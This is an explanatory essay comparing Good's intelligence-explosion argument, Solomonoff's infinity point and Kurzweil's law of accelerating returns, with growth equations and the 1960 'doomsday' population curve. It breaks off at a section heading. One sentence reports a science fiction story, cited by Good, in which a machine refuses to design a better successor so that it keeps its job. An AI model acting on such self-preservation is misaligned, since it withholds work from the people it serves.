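# The intelligence explosion, the infinity point and the law of accelerating returns, and how they relate

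## What the three ideas claim

The intelligence explosion, the infinity point and the law of accelerating returns are three ideas about how fast technology can advance. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical study of artificial intelligence (AI), wrote of an "infinity point" in 1985, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay. The three are different kinds of claim, and evidence that bears on one may not bear on the others. All three are called the "singularity", however, and many writers treat them as a single idea.

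Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This is a causal argument, so a critic has to dispute one of its steps, for instance by arguing that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Good did not specify a growth rate or a particular curve.

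An infinity point is the date at which a model of progress gives an infinite value. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations to model a research community that buys ever cheaper machine researchers. He used the term for the moment at which the community in the model becomes infinitely large. This result follows mathematically from the equations and can be checked by hand. Observation could refute only the claim that the equations describe the world.

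Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, held that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. Its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially. A process that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. The law is an empirical generalisation with an explanation, so later data can break the pattern. It also doesn't require an ultraintelligent designer. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, illustrated the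 feedback with computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, while their successors use workstations that work out many of the details of the next generation.

### Where the names come from

Solomonoff wrote "infinity point" twice in the 1985 paper and never called it a hypothesis. That label appears to start with the computer scientist Eray Özkural, who wrote in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) that Solomonoff had proposed "the infinity point hypothesis, also known as the singularity". Özkural kept the sentence when the paper came out in 2013 in a memorial volume for Solomonoff.

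Özkural described the hypothesis as exponentially accelerating progress, caused by human-level AIs working alongside scientists, that continues without limit within a short, finite time. This description combines all three ideas. Machines that do research are close to Good's mechanism, exponential acceleration is what Kurzweil's law describes, and unlimited progress by a definite date is Solomonoff's infinity point. Taken literally, the last two conflict, because exponential growth is finite at every date. Özkural added that in practice one should expect only a finite, if significant, factor of improvement. He also called Solomonoff's paper the first on the subject. It was the first to use the term, but Good had written about machines designing better machines twenty years earlier.

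"Singularity" has a longer history. In mathematics it commonly means a point at which a function grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote in 1958 that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later gave the word the sense that made it popular. In a January 1983 column in *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept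 in Elon University's records of early predictions, Vinge explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

So Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction. A forecaster reaches it once the beings who make the decisions are much cleverer than the forecaster, even if no quantity becomes infinite.

Kurzweil also uses the word "singularity" for a stretch of very steep growth, but one that stays finite. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that progress will "appear to explode into infinity", but only from the limited perspective of present-day humans, and that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, includes a graph of 1/x to explain where the word comes from. On the next page, Kurzweil repeats that growth rates in technology "remain finite, although extraordinarily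 large".

Later writers have often lost these distinctions. In a 2024 critique, the philosopher David Thorstad lists Good and Solomonoff together as defenders of one "singularity hypothesis". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) introduces Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, then traces the name to a function that has shot off toward infinity, a reading Kurzweil rejects. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), a survey that counts nine meanings of the term, Sandberg complains that people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume a technological singularity must be a mathematical one. Toby Walsh corrects this assumption in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), explaining that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth.

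Usage of the term "singularity" has not become clearer. On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are in the singularity. A University of Sydney commentary replied that the term has a precise meaning, and credited Vinge with a definition that combines machines improving themselves, rapid acceleration and the end of humans' ability to predict the future. Gary Marcus, by contrast, wrote of the term in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, "Not that anyone even ..."

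### Three growth laws

The differences between the ideas are easiest to see in numbers, which requires differential equations. A differential equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes, usually in terms of how large it already is. Let W be some measure of technology, such as the computation that a dollar buys, and set W = 1 at the start. Then dW/dt is the speed at which W is rising, in units per year.

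The equation dW/dt = 0.1W means that W always grows at a yearly rate equal to a tenth of its current size. If W starts at 1, it first grows at a rate of 0.1 a year, so after a tenth of a year it is about 1.01. The rate is then 0.101 a year, so the next tenth of a year adds slightly more. Solving the equation means finding the curve that these steps approach as they become infinitely small.

All three laws below start at W = 1 with growth of 10% a year. They differ in what happens to that percentage as W rises.

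In **exponential growth**, dW/dt = 0.1W, so W always grows at a rate of 10% a year. The solution is W = e^(0.1t), where t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. W doubles every 6.9 years, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million.

**Double exponential growth** occurs when dW/dt = 0.1W(1 + ln W), where ln W is the natural logarithm of W, the power to which e must be raised to get W. Each doubling of W adds 0.69 to ln W, and so adds about seven percentage points to the growth rate. If u = ln W, then du/dt is the percentage growth rate of W, so du/dt = 0.1(1 + u). This means 1 + u grows exponentially. If W = 1 at t = 0, then 1 + u starts at 1 and W = e^(e^(0.1t) − 1), which is an exponential with another exponential in its exponent.

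**Hyperbolic growth** follows the equation dW/dt = 0.1W². The percentage growth rate is 10% multiplied by W, so it doubles whenever W doubles. 1/W starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, which gives W = 1/(1 − 0.1t). After ten years, 1/W reaches zero and W is infinite.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
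| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | no valid value |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Hyperbolic W takes 5 years to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 years to reach 4 and 1.25 years to reach 8. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 years.

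Shrinking doubling times lead to infinity at a finite date only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The doubling times of the double exponential keep shrinking, from 5.3 years to 3.4, 2.5 and 2.0, but too slowly to meet this condition, so the curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's three doubling times for computing, which fall from three years to one, are therefore compatible with either a double exponential or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

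Sandberg's survey discusses a more general law, dX/dt = gX^φ, in which the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly present knowledge speeds up the growth of knowledge. At φ = 1 growth is exponential. Any value above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, which comes after 1/(g(φ − 1)) years if X starts at 1. With g at 10% a year, that means 10 years for φ = 2, 20 years for φ = 1.5 and 100 years for φ = 1.1. Double exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but is itself eventually overtaken by growth with any φ above 1.

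### Reading the curves

At year 2 the double exponential and hyperbolic values differ by about 0.2%. Both laws start with a growth rate of 10%, and in both the rate at first climbs by one percentage point a year, so early measurements are almost no help in telling them apart. Even the plain exponential is only 2% lower. Kurzweil warns that people underestimate exponential growth because a short piece of the curve looks like a straight line, and short pieces of faster curves are similarly hard to distinguish. By year 5 the gap between the hyperbolic and the double exponential is still under 5%, less than the error in many historical estimates of technology or output. The curves separate plainly only around year 9, when nine-tenths of the time to the supposed infinity has passed. A good fit to early data is therefore weak evidence for or against a finite-time singularity.

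The predicted date is also sensitive to the starting growth rate. If that rate is 9% instead of 10% in the hyperbolic law, the infinity point moves from year 10 to a little after year 11.

The infinity at year 10 should not be taken literally. Under the hyperbolic law, W reaches 100 with a tenth of a year to go, 1,000 about 33 days later and 10,000 about three days after that. At some point, whatever W measures would need more energy, materials or time than exist, and the equation doesn't account for these limits. It also gives meaningless values after year 10, such as W = −10 at year 11. Solomonoff drew the usual scientific conclusion about the 1985 model, that such infinities indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations".

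Sandberg describes economists who reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or starts from nothing at a definite date in the past. In the general law above, the first criterion excludes every φ above 1 and the second excludes every φ below 1, leaving only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time. A curve with a singularity may describe present growth well and fail later, when a factor the model omits becomes dominant. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends its own equations in the same way, granting that nothing can actually reach the infinite level.

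Sandberg has the stronger argument. Physicists and engineers routinely use equations that fail at extremes, and the economists' second condition is an odd test for a model of the next few decades. But a modeller who uses this defence concedes that the equation will fail before the infinity point, and so cannot tell from the equation alone how large W will get first. A failure at W = 3 would mean a very different future from a failure at W = 10,000.

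## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1965

The idea that technology was heading for a break with the past is older than the argument that machines would cause it. A year after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann* their conversation about an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

Ulam's single sentence on the subject gives no date for the conversation and reports it indirectly, so the wording may be Ulam's and not von Neumann's. Both men knew the technical meaning of "essential singularity". Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, whereas 1/x near zero just grows in size without limit. The term would suit a breakdown of prediction better than a quantity growing to infinity, but Ulam did not explain the choice of words. He also did not connect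 the remark with von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata or mention machines that design machines. Vinge later read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress, without superhuman intelligence.

### Three versions of the argument

Good argued that machines designing better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. He gave the first of three versions of this argument in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on December 17, 1958. IBM issued the lecture as a report the following June, titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it dealt with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million. People could then set it to work designing an even better machine,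 and at that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

In the same passage Good argued that the change would be abrupt. A mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near some "critical size", so the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be short. Good therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, since they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The claim about critical size is separate from the claim that machines would design machines. The first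 useful machine could arrive suddenly and never design another, and self-improvement could begin with machines that had been fairly useful for decades. Good turned out to be wrong about critical size, because programs for chess, search and translation were useful long before any of them came near general human ability.

Three years later, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms took only about a million of those years. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a small percentage more would then be enough to reach "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design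 a larger and far more economical one. Explosive progress in science would follow, with great advances in medicine and other fields every month.

The inference from evolution is weak because it uses the time natural selection took over each stage to estimate how much effort that stage would take an engineer. Yet in the IBM lecture Good had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and given this as a reason to think engineers could do better.

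The 1962 essay is also the most cautious of the three. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition only compares progress with the past, so it would include a science that advanced ten times faster than any before it and then stopped. Good also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as retrieving information, and the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women of genius. Good thought it "odds on" (more likely than not) that there was no such ceiling.

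Another of the essay's notes suggests why intelligence might have a limit. A brain might be impossible to organise above a certain number of neurons, just as businesses and countries can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but Good preferred other explanations. A larger head might make people top-heavy, and neurons may already be as small as they can get without too much noise in their signals. These limits come from having a human body, so a machine could escape at least the limit on head size. An editor added a paragraph at the end of the essay saying that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

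In the 1965 paper, which he first drafted in April 1963, Good required more of the machine that starts the process. In 1959 it only had to be good enough to design a better machine, and in 1962 it was roughly a mechanical Newton. In 1965 it had to far surpass every person at every intellectual task. Such a machine would also be better at design, which makes the next step of the argument easier to accept, but it would be harder to build.

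Good dealt with that difficulty in one sentence. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But if people could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent machine, one far more capable than Newton. He gave no evidence for this estimate, and his whole argument is sensitive to it. If an ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much as one of human ability, people might build the lesser machine and never go further.

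### Good's forecasts

In the 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between about 1972 and the end of 1988. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which Good again called odds on. The 1962 essay gives a single year for "when all this will come to pass": 1978, the middle of the earlier range.

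By 1965 Good had dropped the specific date of 1978 given in his earlier essay. He now thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. This forecast appears in the paper's conclusions, which Good described as primarily his own opinions. He also expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development, so he must have expected the ultraintelligent machine later than 1978.

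The twentieth century ended without such a machine. This counts against Good's estimates of how hard the first one would be to build, including his idea that it would cost only twice as much as a machine of ordinary ability. It does not refute his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed. His guesses about its design were better. In the 1965 paper, he expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language very well, which is a fair description of the leading AI models of 2026. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters, which have proved unnecessary.

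### The steps of the 1965 argument

James Barrat, in a book extract published by Gizmodo, calls the 1965 passage "a simple and elegant proof". As a proof it is incomplete, because it relies on premises that Good did not state. With these added, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any individual person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
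3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any individual person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. Each machine in turn does design a better one.
7. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound, since they only apply a definition. The problem is the word "people" in step 4. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but large groups design computers, using knowledge that much larger groups have built up. Suppose that 5,000 engineers and scientists designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that it can do the work of 50 of them. It far surpasses each of them, but adding it to the team increases the team's output by only 1%. The definition doesn't guarantee that the machine alone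 could match what the 5,000 did together, let alone improve on it.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list by members of an online forum, quotes a related objection from the physicist David Deutsch. He sees no reason to treat AI as an exception among technologies, because "we already have billions of humans". The list's reply is that digital minds have advantages in speed, copying and coordination. Good had already made part of this reply in 1962, when he pointed out that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as a single machine, while human committees depend on speech, which is slow.

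The reply works if copies are cheap. In the example above, a hundred copies would equal the original team. In 1965, Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost $100 billion, or ten dollars per artificial neuron, so a hundred copies would cost $10 trillion. For an AI that is a program running on ordinary computers, the main cost of another copy is the computers it runs on. The argument therefore has a gap, but cheap hardware could close it. Solomonoff's 1985 model avoids the problem by starting with a community of machines.

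Step 6 moves from the claim that a machine can design a better one to the claim that it will. The machine might refuse, and Good mentioned a science fiction story in which one does so because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This addresses motive but not the practical work. Somebody has to pay for each new machine, manufacture its parts and test it, and a better designer does not automatically make any of this cheaper or faster.

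*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues against the possibility of even one improvement. It ranks idealised machines by their mathematical knowledge, using ordinals, which are numbers that continue counting past infinity. Suppose a machine designs a successor, and knows both the successor's code and that everything the successor believes about mathematics is true. The designer can then work out whatever the successor knows and go one step beyond it, so the designer ranks higher. Since a descending sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps, a chain of machines designing machines in this way must end too. The result does not completely rule out an explosion if several designers collaborate.

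The weak point is the assumption that designers know their creations to be truthful. Engineers who train a neural network know the code that trains it, but they cannot guarantee that everything it outputs will be true. Good expected this kind of limit, and in a note to his 1962 essay he proposed that a machine has made a judgement when it reaches a decision whose logic its designers do not fully understand. The theorem may constrain machines that build only successors they can prove reliable, but it hardly constrains designers who work by trial and error.

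Good concludes both that human intelligence would be left far behind and that there would be an intelligence explosion. The first claim is true by definition once an ultraintelligent machine is switched on. The second needs an argument, because it depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to arrive, and step 6 specifies neither. For example, all the premises hold if a machine spends fifty years designing a successor 0.1% better than itself.

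### A model of successive machines

A small model defines these two missing quantities. The first ultraintelligent machine has a capability of 1, and each machine designs and builds a more capable successor. The gain is the increase in capability from one machine to the next, and the design time is the time it takes to design and build the next machine. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and allows for a combination of both.

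In all four cases below, the first machine takes one year to produce a successor with a capability of 2. The cases differ only in what happens afterwards.

| Generation | Gains halve, times constant | Doubling, times constant | Doubling, times halve | Doubling, times double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1 at year 0 | 1 at year 0 | 1 at year 0 | 1 at year 0 |
| 1 | 2 at year 1 | 2 at year 1 | 2 at year 1 | 2 at year 1 |
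| 2 | 2.5 at year 2 | 4 at year 2 | 4 at year 1.5 | 4 at year 3 |
| 3 | 2.75 at year 3 | 8 at year 3 | 8 at year 1.75 | 8 at year 7 |
| 4 | 2.875 at year 4 | 16 at year 4 | 16 at year 1.875 | 16 at year 15 |
| 10 | 2.998 at year 10 | 1,024 at year 10 | 1,024 at year 1.998 | 1,024 at year 1,023 |

**Capability levels off** when the gains shrink fast enough. For example, if capability starts at 1 and successive machines add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the gains sum to 2. Capability then approaches 3 but never exceeds it, even though each machine is better than the one that designed it.

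Growth is exponential when each machine doubles the capability of the last and every doubling takes a year. Capability then grows without limit, but it is finite at every date.

**Capability reaches infinity** when each machine doubles capability in half the time the previous one needed. The design times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. The points in this column lie exactly on the hyperbolic curve W = 1/(1 − t/2), so this case is a finite-time singularity.

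**Growth slows** when each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Capability in this column equals the number of years plus one, so it rises in a straight line. It has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Critics often object that later improvements will be smaller, but this alone does not imply a ceiling. If capability starts at 1 and successive generations add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it eventually passes any number. In practice that might hardly matter, since capability would be 3.9 after ten generations and only about 15.4 after a million.

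Design times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also have an infinite sum, so they produce no infinity point. If every machine doubles capability on that schedule, growth is close to a double exponential. Capability can stay finite even when the design times have a finite sum. With both the halving times and the halving gains, for example, infinitely many generations pass within two years, but capability rises only to 3.

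One way to get halving times is for each machine to think twice as fast as its designer. If a design always takes one year of the designing machine's own time, outside observers would see the third column of cases, with infinity after two years. By the machines' own clocks, the same history is a doubling every year without end. *Can Intelligence Explode?* asks whether anyone inside such a process would notice an explosion if everything sped up uniformly.

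In reality not everything would speed up. A designer who thinks twice as fast does not make a chip plant or an experiment run twice as fast. If manufacturing each generation takes at least a tenth of a year, the time per generation cannot shrink toward zero, and capability no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Growth could still be extremely fast, because doubling every tenth of a year multiplies capability by 1,024 each year.

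The model also assumes a scale on which "twice as capable" has a meaning. Good offered no such scale, and the choice of scale affects the shape of the curve. If we count doublings instead of capability itself, the exponential column becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line. *Can Intelligence Explode?* recounts how the philosopher David Chalmers worked around the lack of a definition by arguing that many cognitive capacities go along with intelligence and that these might explode. This helps if each capacity has a natural unit, such as the number of working designs a machine produces in a year.

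Good's premises hold in all four columns, because every machine designs a better one. Good's other remarks point in different directions. The claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary intelligence suggests large gains, at least at first, and the giant strides every month suggest short design times. The worry that brains could be too large to organise suggests that gains would shrink. Even the column that levels off could count as an explosion in the 1962 sense, since a machine already far beyond any human triples in capability within a few years, which might well be faster than any science has ever advanced. Choosing among the columns requires measuring how much harder each successive improvement is to find.

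## Population and output curves that reach infinity, 1960 to 2026

Five years before Good's 1965 paper, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, predicted an infinity point that involved no intelligent machines. They fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and the curve rose to infinity in late 2026. Their article, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* on November 4, 1960. Economists later worked out a theory behind such curves and fitted them to the world economy. The date in the title has now passed, so population records cover the whole period of the prediction.

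### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and faces no dangers. Its birth and death rates are constant, so it grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between them. In most real species, individuals compete for limited food as crowding increases, so the growth rate falls and numbers level off, as they do for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

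The three argued that people might do the opposite because they communicate. Individuals who communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, so the growth rate would rise with the number of people. They called this rate "productivity", by which they meant births minus deaths, not economic output.

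In symbols, if N is the population, its growth rate is a constant multiplied by N^(1/k). The solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where t is the date and t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. K is the population one year before t0, and k determines the shape of the curve.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the curve W = K/(t0 − t)^k to 24 estimates of world population W, from the time of Christ to shortly before 1958, after discarding estimates that seemed to have been copied from one another. The best fit had t0, the year in which the curve reaches infinity, at 2026.87 ± 5.50, with K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a typical error of about 7%. Since k is so close to 1, population growth is almost exactly proportional to W². The yearly growth rate is then roughly one divided by the number of years left before t0, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.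 In 1960, with 67 years left, growth should have been about 1.5% a year and the next doubling should have taken about 34 years.

The exact date in the title was partly a joke. According to the *Science* news report reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the middle of the range of possible dates and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. The "best" value of 2026.87 is mid-November 2026 written as a decimal. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that von Foerster and his co-authors chose the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it. This would have made little difference, because the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032.

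The article also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday using the same equation and the population estimates of their own day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, according to the article, the prediction required extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation.

That figure makes the extrapolation look much safer than it was. Two thousand years of data covered only four or five doublings of the population, while the last 4% of the time had to contain infinitely many. Extrapolated backward, the formula gives a reasonable population of about 200,000 a million years ago, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

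### The prediction and the record

The table compares the formula's values for January 1 of each year with the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Populations are in billions. The formula's growth rates are for January 1, and the actual rates are for the whole year.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
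| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.9% |

For more than three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Papers on World Population* includes a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the population that year was about 7% above the prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, dates the formula's loss of accuracy to around 1993.

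The growth rates show the failure much earlier. Actual growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963 and has been below the formula's rate since the mid-1970s. Unusually fast growth in the 1960s had pushed the actual population above the predicted one, so comparing only the totals would have hidden the break for about twenty years. At the start of 1994 the two populations were almost identical, at 5.6 billion, but the formula predicted growth of 3% a year, twice the true rate.

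On November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.33 billion people, 2.8 times as many as in 1960, and the population was growing by 0.83% a year.

The formula was certain to fail eventually because, as demographers quickly pointed out, a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The formula has required faster doubling than that since about May 2025. Actual growth departed from the curve half a century before the curve neared that limit, because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the present global birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), women have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. The population is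 still growing, mainly because so many people are young, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The 1960 article had called for this change. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This meant roughly halving the birth rate, to "just a little above two children" per family. Von Foerster and his co-authors expected the mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found a letter that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent von Foerster that November. She was closer to the truth than the article when she wrote that overpopulation would soon be regulated if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

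In an October 2026 commentary in *Science*, quoted by Slashdot, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the article's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the article was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha discussed it with von Foerster, whose aim was to show that a fixed model of such a system is hopeless and that people should act before finite resources force them to.

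The subtitle supports Rocha's reading of the intent, since it makes the infinity conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. But Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who uses the same method seriously. The curve fit two thousand years of data well, and nothing in the fit indicated that the trend was about to end.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The engineers had an equation that fitted, but only a loose explanation of why it did. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived nearly the same equation from two assumptions that economists already used separately.

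The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. Let A be the level of technology and p the number of people, all working a fixed amount of land. Total output is A × p^α, where α (alpha) is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/p^(1−α). When output per person rises above the level at which births balance deaths, population grows until output per person falls back to that level. Output per person is therefore constant in the long run, so population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer suggests that α is about two-thirds, which makes the exponent about 3, so doubling the level of technology eventually supports about eight times as many people.

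The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists without having to invent it again. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate g × p.

These two assumptions form a loop. With α at two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms, so its growth rate is 3gp. In general,

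dp/dt = (g/(1 − α)) × p²

which is the hyperbolic law. More people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. Nobody in this loop has to be cleverer than their ancestors.

Kremer tested whether the population growth rate is proportional to population, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people went with an extra 0.52 percentage points of yearly growth, and differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. For 1700, when there were 610 million people, the rule predicts growth of 0.32% a year, compared with 0.33% in Kremer's data. For 1900, the two figures are 0.85% and 0.83%. For the 1980s, the rule predicts 2.3%, well above the actual 1.8%. If the rule is applied from 1960 onward, population reaches infinity in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

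The exact relationship is less certain than it appears from these figures. When Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced observations, the effect of an additional billion people doubled to 1.11 percentage points. Growth still rose with population, but was no longer proportional to it.

Kremer's other test compared societies that had no contact with one another after the seas rose at the end of the last ice age, such as those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Technology advanced faster in regions with more land, and so more people to begin with. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on fitting a curve through time. It supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but there are too few separate regions to establish the precise growth law.

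The hyperbola, and with it the infinity point, also depends on how the assumptions are written as equations. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee in which population and technology also drive each other. Lee chose different mathematical forms, and the solutions are double exponentials, which are finite at every date.

### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately. This is a fair approximation while technology improves slowly, but the required population growth rate keeps rising, and people can reproduce only so fast. Eventually technology improves too quickly for population to keep up, and output per person starts to rise. Kremer's fuller model adds that births fall once people are rich enough, for reasons such as longer education and the higher value of parents' time. Population growth then slows even as technology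 keeps improving.

In the fuller model, the same process that causes hyperbolic growth also ends it. Kremer wrote thirty years after growth peaked, so he was explaining a change that had already happened rather than forecasting one.

Population can also lose its hold on technology if ideas become harder to find. Kremer allows for this with a research equation adapted from the economist Charles Jones:

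dA/dt = g × p^ψ × A^φ

As before, φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to create more, while ψ (psi) measures how total research output responds to the number of people. Kremer's illustrative estimates are φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. Because φ is below 1, technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling if the population is constant. If the population grows by 1% a year for reasons unrelated to technology, technology grows steadily at 1.2/(1 − 0.4) = 2% a year. But if population depends on technology, as in Malthus's theory, the same research equation produces a hyperbola.

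So an infinity point requires the number of researchers to increase fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses models of this kind to explain why growth in the leading economies has not sped up since 1880. Higher output no longer led to more people, so the feedback was missing.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated by itself, regardless of population. This would match the population record only if φ were about 4, in which case a doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War with no such increase in its growth rate, which is good evidence that people were an essential part of the historical loop.

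### One curve or several eras

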